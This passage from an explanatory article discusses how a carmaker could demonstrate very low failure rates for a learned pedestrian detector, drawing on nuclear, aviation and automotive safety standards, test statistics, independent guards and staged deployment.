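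A companion guide on safety-related systems gives much more cautious advice on control systems whose failure could start an accident. If such a system gets through two years of commissioning without failing, ONR would let the operator assume 0.5 failures a year, or 5.7 × 10^-5 per hour. A system with that failure rate would run for two years without failing 37% of the time. The operator then has to rely mainly on other systems for safety, as ONR intends.

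ONR also warns against averaging a system's failure rate over its actions. If a control system with 100 actions fails once a year, an analyst cannot assume that each action fails once in 100 years, because a single action may cause all the failures. The plant needs enough protection against each action in case that action is the one responsible. For the same reason, a carmaker should not assume that a detector's misses are spread evenly over adults, children and people in wheelchairs.

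The nuclear cap would rule out claiming the detector's target of 10^-5 failures per emergency, however long the carmaker tested. A year without failures in 100 cars supports a claim of 10^-3 at 99% confidence, and a little over five years would support 10^-4. The carmaker would need another system to reduce the failure rate by the remaining factor of ten.

It could also make failures less harmful. If the car drove so slowly that only one missed pedestrian in 340 died, instead of one in ten, a clean year would be enough to show that the detector meets its allowance of 10^-8 deaths per hour. Moving the whole project to quieter streets would not help in this way, because emergencies would become rarer in the test as well as in use, and the bound after a clean year would still be 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour.

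The main objection to claiming less is that some useful systems need stronger claims. In *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), an expert committee of the US National Research Council recommends that developers limit a system's functions and complexity when they cannot produce the necessary evidence at reasonable cost. If no acceptable compromise exists, the committee accepts that it may be impossible to build the system with current technology.

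### Required practice instead of a number

Aviation kept its demanding target for the aircraft but excluded software errors from the calculation. The committee behind DO-178B, the earlier version of the airborne software standard, looked for a way to set numerical limits on software errors but found no method it could trust at the required level, so it gave developers guidelines on good practice instead. Its successor, DO-178C, takes the same approach and grades software from level A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where a failure has no effect on safety.

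Littlewood and Strigini object that this amounts to requiring a very low failure probability, admitting that nobody can prove it, and then certifying the aircraft on weaker evidence. If the limit of 10^-9 comes from a risk analysis, it has to apply to failures from every cause, including design mistakes. At the least, they want analysts to calculate how much the overall risk would rise if the software were worse than assumed.

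Ashmore uses an example to show what can go wrong otherwise. A system fails if part C fails, or if a program A and its mechanical backup B both fail. The failure rates of B and C are 10^-2 and 10^-5. Analysts commonly assign software an implausibly low failure rate, such as 10^-31, which makes C appear responsible for nearly all the risk. But if the evidence supports only 10^-2 for A, the chance that A and B both fail is 10^-4, ten times the failure rate of C. Engineers who relied on the first calculation would spend money on improving C instead of A or B.

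The service record of airborne software suggests that its development rules work well. But that record comes from hand-written code, and some of the rules mean little for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, give the example of coverage, a measure of how much of a program the tests have exercised. Every input exercises all of a network's units to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. A reviewer also cannot trace an individual weight to a requirement, as they could with a line of code.

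Under this approach, the carmaker would document how it collected its images and how it trained and tested the detector, and an assessor would check the work. This would probably uncover faults, but it would not establish whether the detector's failure rate is closer to 3.4 × 10^-6 or 10^-7. There is also no long service record yet that links the new practices for learned components to a low rate of dangerous failures.

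### Giving up very low claims

The simplest response is to stop making claims that nobody can demonstrate. In *Taking Software Seriously*, Ladkin (2005) reports that good practice at the time left less than one defect per 1,000 lines of code, and that the best developers he knew had got down to one in 25,000. He sees no way to be confident, before testing, that software with this many faults fails less than once in a million hours. Without that prior confidence, no feasible test can establish it either. He puts the practical limit of statistical testing at about one failure in 100,000 hours.

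Some organisations set a safety target and then try to show that they have met it. When the target is below one accident per million hours, Ladkin and his colleagues look for mistakes in the argument and, he says, inevitably find them. Other organisations follow a prescribed development process, but nobody has shown that following one reliably correlates with product quality. Ladkin thinks better of developers who use mathematical methods and measure the results, since these methods eliminate whole classes of errors. But even these developers cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates, and he advises giving up such claims.

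On this view, the carmaker should claim only that a year of testing supports a rate of at most one dangerous failure in 290,000 hours. That is about three times better than Ladkin's practical limit, because the test used 100 cars.

This is the most honest of the responses, but it leaves the risk analysis incomplete. The target of 10^-7 came from a judgement about how many deaths people will accept, and the difficulty of demonstrating the target does not change that judgement. Littlewood and Strigini point out that if nobody can show that a computer meets its requirement, nobody can show that the larger system around it is safe enough either. The carmaker would have to accept a higher risk openly, abandon the car, or change the design so that it depends less on the detector.

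### A modest target with a simple guard

Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety functions into simple subsystems that are as separate as possible from the rest. They noticed that some aircraft designers were instead planning to run all the software on a few large computers.

In work for ONR, the consultancy Adelard has adapted the idea of a separate safety function to learned components. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) describes a learned component that controls a process within hard limits, and another that can shut the process down but has a conventional system as backup. In both cases, the learned component needs only a modest reliability claim. Adelard rates a component's risk by the consequences of a failure and by how easily a monitor can detect the failure. It leaves out failure frequency because this may be hard to determine for learned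 components.

A missed pedestrian is difficult for a monitor to detect if it checks only the network's output. It could flag an impossible report, such as a person moving 50 metres between two images, but "no pedestrian ahead" is the normal output on most roads and looks the same when it is wrong. The monitor therefore needs independent information about the road, which is why the emergency brake in the earlier two-channel example has its own radar.

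That example set aside half the allowance, 5 × 10^-6, for causes of failure common to both channels. A clean year of testing supports a better figure for the network than the example assumed, 3.4 × 10^-4, so the brake's permitted chance of containing a dangerous fault becomes

(10^-5 − 5 × 10^-6) / (3.4 × 10^-4) = 0.015

The carmaker now has to justify a 98.5% probability that the brake has no dangerous fault, instead of 99.5%. With a simple guard, one year of testing could therefore be enough for the original target. But the claim also depends on figures for the brake and for common causes, which the test drives don't provide. If an assessor insisted on the British nuclear minimum of 10^-5 for common causes, that figure alone would use up the whole allowance.

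Testing can provide some of the evidence for the brake. Ashmore suggests that if only a few million inputs should trigger a monitor, developers can try them all. Suppose the brake's decision depends only on distance, measured in centimetres up to 100 metres, and closing speed, measured in tenths of a kilometre per hour up to 100 km/h. That gives 10 million combinations. One processor core could try them all in under nine hours at 320 tests a second, the speed Ashmore reports for a different program. This would check the brake's decisions, but not whether the radar measures distance correctly.

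Several weak guards may not adequately replace a carmaker's one well-verified guard, because they may share a fault. Five systems that each fail one time in ten would together fail only once in 100,000 emergencies if they were independent, but ONR tells its inspectors to be wary of this argument because of possible shared faults. It limits the combined claim for such low-integrity systems to about one failure in ten, the same as for one of them. For claims of fewer than one failure in 10,000 emergencies, it normally expects one of the systems to be simple hardware.

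Adelard itself cautions that a guard may restrict a learned component so much that it has no advantage over conventional equipment. If the emergency brake can stop for everyone the network misses, the car may not need the network. The network can still brake earlier and more gently, and it can recognise a person at the kerb who has not yet stepped into the road. These benefits are mostly comfort and convenience, and the safety claim depends heavily on the brake.

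### Release in stages

The carmaker could also put the detector into service before demonstrating the target and gather the remaining evidence from operation. Adelard recommends this order for nuclear plants, beginning with learned components that have little effect on safety. World Nuclear News' *UK regulators consider application of AI in nuclear sector* reports that a trial by British regulators also led to a recommendation for phased deployment.

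Suppose the carmaker doubles its total hours every year, with all cars driving day and night and no dangerous failures.

| Year | Cars | Total hours | Bound at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (testing) | 100 | 0.9 million | 3.4 × 10^-6 per hour |
| 2 | 100 | 1.8 million | 1.7 × 10^-6 |
| 3 | 200 | 3.5 million | 8.5 × 10^-7 |
| 4 | 400 | 7.0 million | 4.3 × 10^-7 |
| 5 | 800 | 14.0 million | 2.1 × 10^-7 |
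| 6 | 1,600 | 28.0 million | 1.1 × 10^-7 |

If the fleet doubles again, the carmaker reaches 30 million hours less than a month into the seventh year, instead of after 34 years with 100 cars. Doubling also limits the harm, because each year's driving equals all the driving before it. Even a detector with a failure rate at the latest upper bound would have only about three dangerous failures in the next year, causing 0.3 deaths on average. By contrast, releasing 100,000 cars straight after the test year could kill about 12 people in the first year.

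The main objection is that the carmaker exposes the public to a risk it has not yet shown to be acceptable. Many of the people at risk are pedestrians, who did not buy the car and never agreed to take part. The authorities can reduce the danger by starting with a small fleet and low speeds, but they cannot remove it.

The carmaker also needs a rule for what to do after a failure. A detector that exactly meets the target has only a 7% chance of completing years two to six without failing, so a failure will probably interrupt the schedule even if the detector is adequate.

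The schedule also assumes that the carmaker uses the same network throughout. If yearly retraining restarts the count, the carmaker needs about 3,400 cars to demonstrate the target before the next version. Expanding to new cities causes a similar problem. A recommendation from the British trial was to assume that existing training data are no longer adequate when an AI system moves to a new operation. If the same caution applies to test hours, the carmaker cannot simply add up hours from different cities.

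### Current rules for learned components

Authorities and standards bodies are mostly combining required practices with limits on what learned components may do. On 10 November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, which proposes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the European Union AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. On 3 June 2026, EASA also proposed a third issue of its AI guidance, known as the concept paper.

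In September, EASA (2026) told Asian and Pacific aviation authorities how it approaches AI. It insists that AI "cannot lower safety expectations" and asks for evidence about the training data, the conditions of use, robustness and monitoring in service. It also wants a clear link between this evidence and the aircraft's safety assessment, where the usual targets apply, but it does not give a failure rate that a network has to meet.

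According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA will at first accept learned components only below levels A and B, and only if developers trained them on labelled examples before use. In aviation, a failure that could kill a small number of people normally calls for level B, so a component with as much responsibility as the pedestrian detector would not qualify. EASA also does not let developers lower a network's level merely because the network is part of a larger system, which limits what they gain by adding a guard.

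The FAA starts with individual projects and low-risk uses. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small level D network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude, and the pilot decides whether to follow the advice. Collins and the FAA used it to agree on the evidence needed to approve a network. Like EASA, the FAA is starting with networks that do not change after release. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) explains that the developer of a network that keeps learning would have to show that every possible change is safe, which is probably infeasible in most cases.

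A joint aviation standard for learned components is also in preparation, numbered ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) opened the draft for comment in August 2025 and called it a "process standard", which puts it in the tradition of DO-178C. That month, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the committee's work programme, gives June 2027 as the target for the supporting information.

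For industry in general, ISO and IEC are preparing a technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. Its first part sets requirements for AI inside a safety function and for conventional safety functions that protect an AI system, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. Developers are to use it with existing functional safety standards, so numerical targets such as the SIL bands would presumably still come from those. The third part, on examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*.

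The car industry has had its own document on AI and safety, ISO/PAS 8800, since 2024. In Europe, a carmaker that adopts the European Commission's indicative value for the whole vehicle would also have to justify the share of that value it assigns to the detector.

The nuclear industry is moving more slowly. Adelard places it at the start of a three-phase plan, with the first low-integrity uses of learned components in one to five years and more critical ones in three to ten. ONR's existing guide would be hard to satisfy even with excellent test results. Nuclear regulators agree, in a common position on safety-critical software published by ONR, that assessors cannot judge software only by testing the finished product. A developer with only test results would probably have to accept ONR's default claim of about three failures in ten demands.
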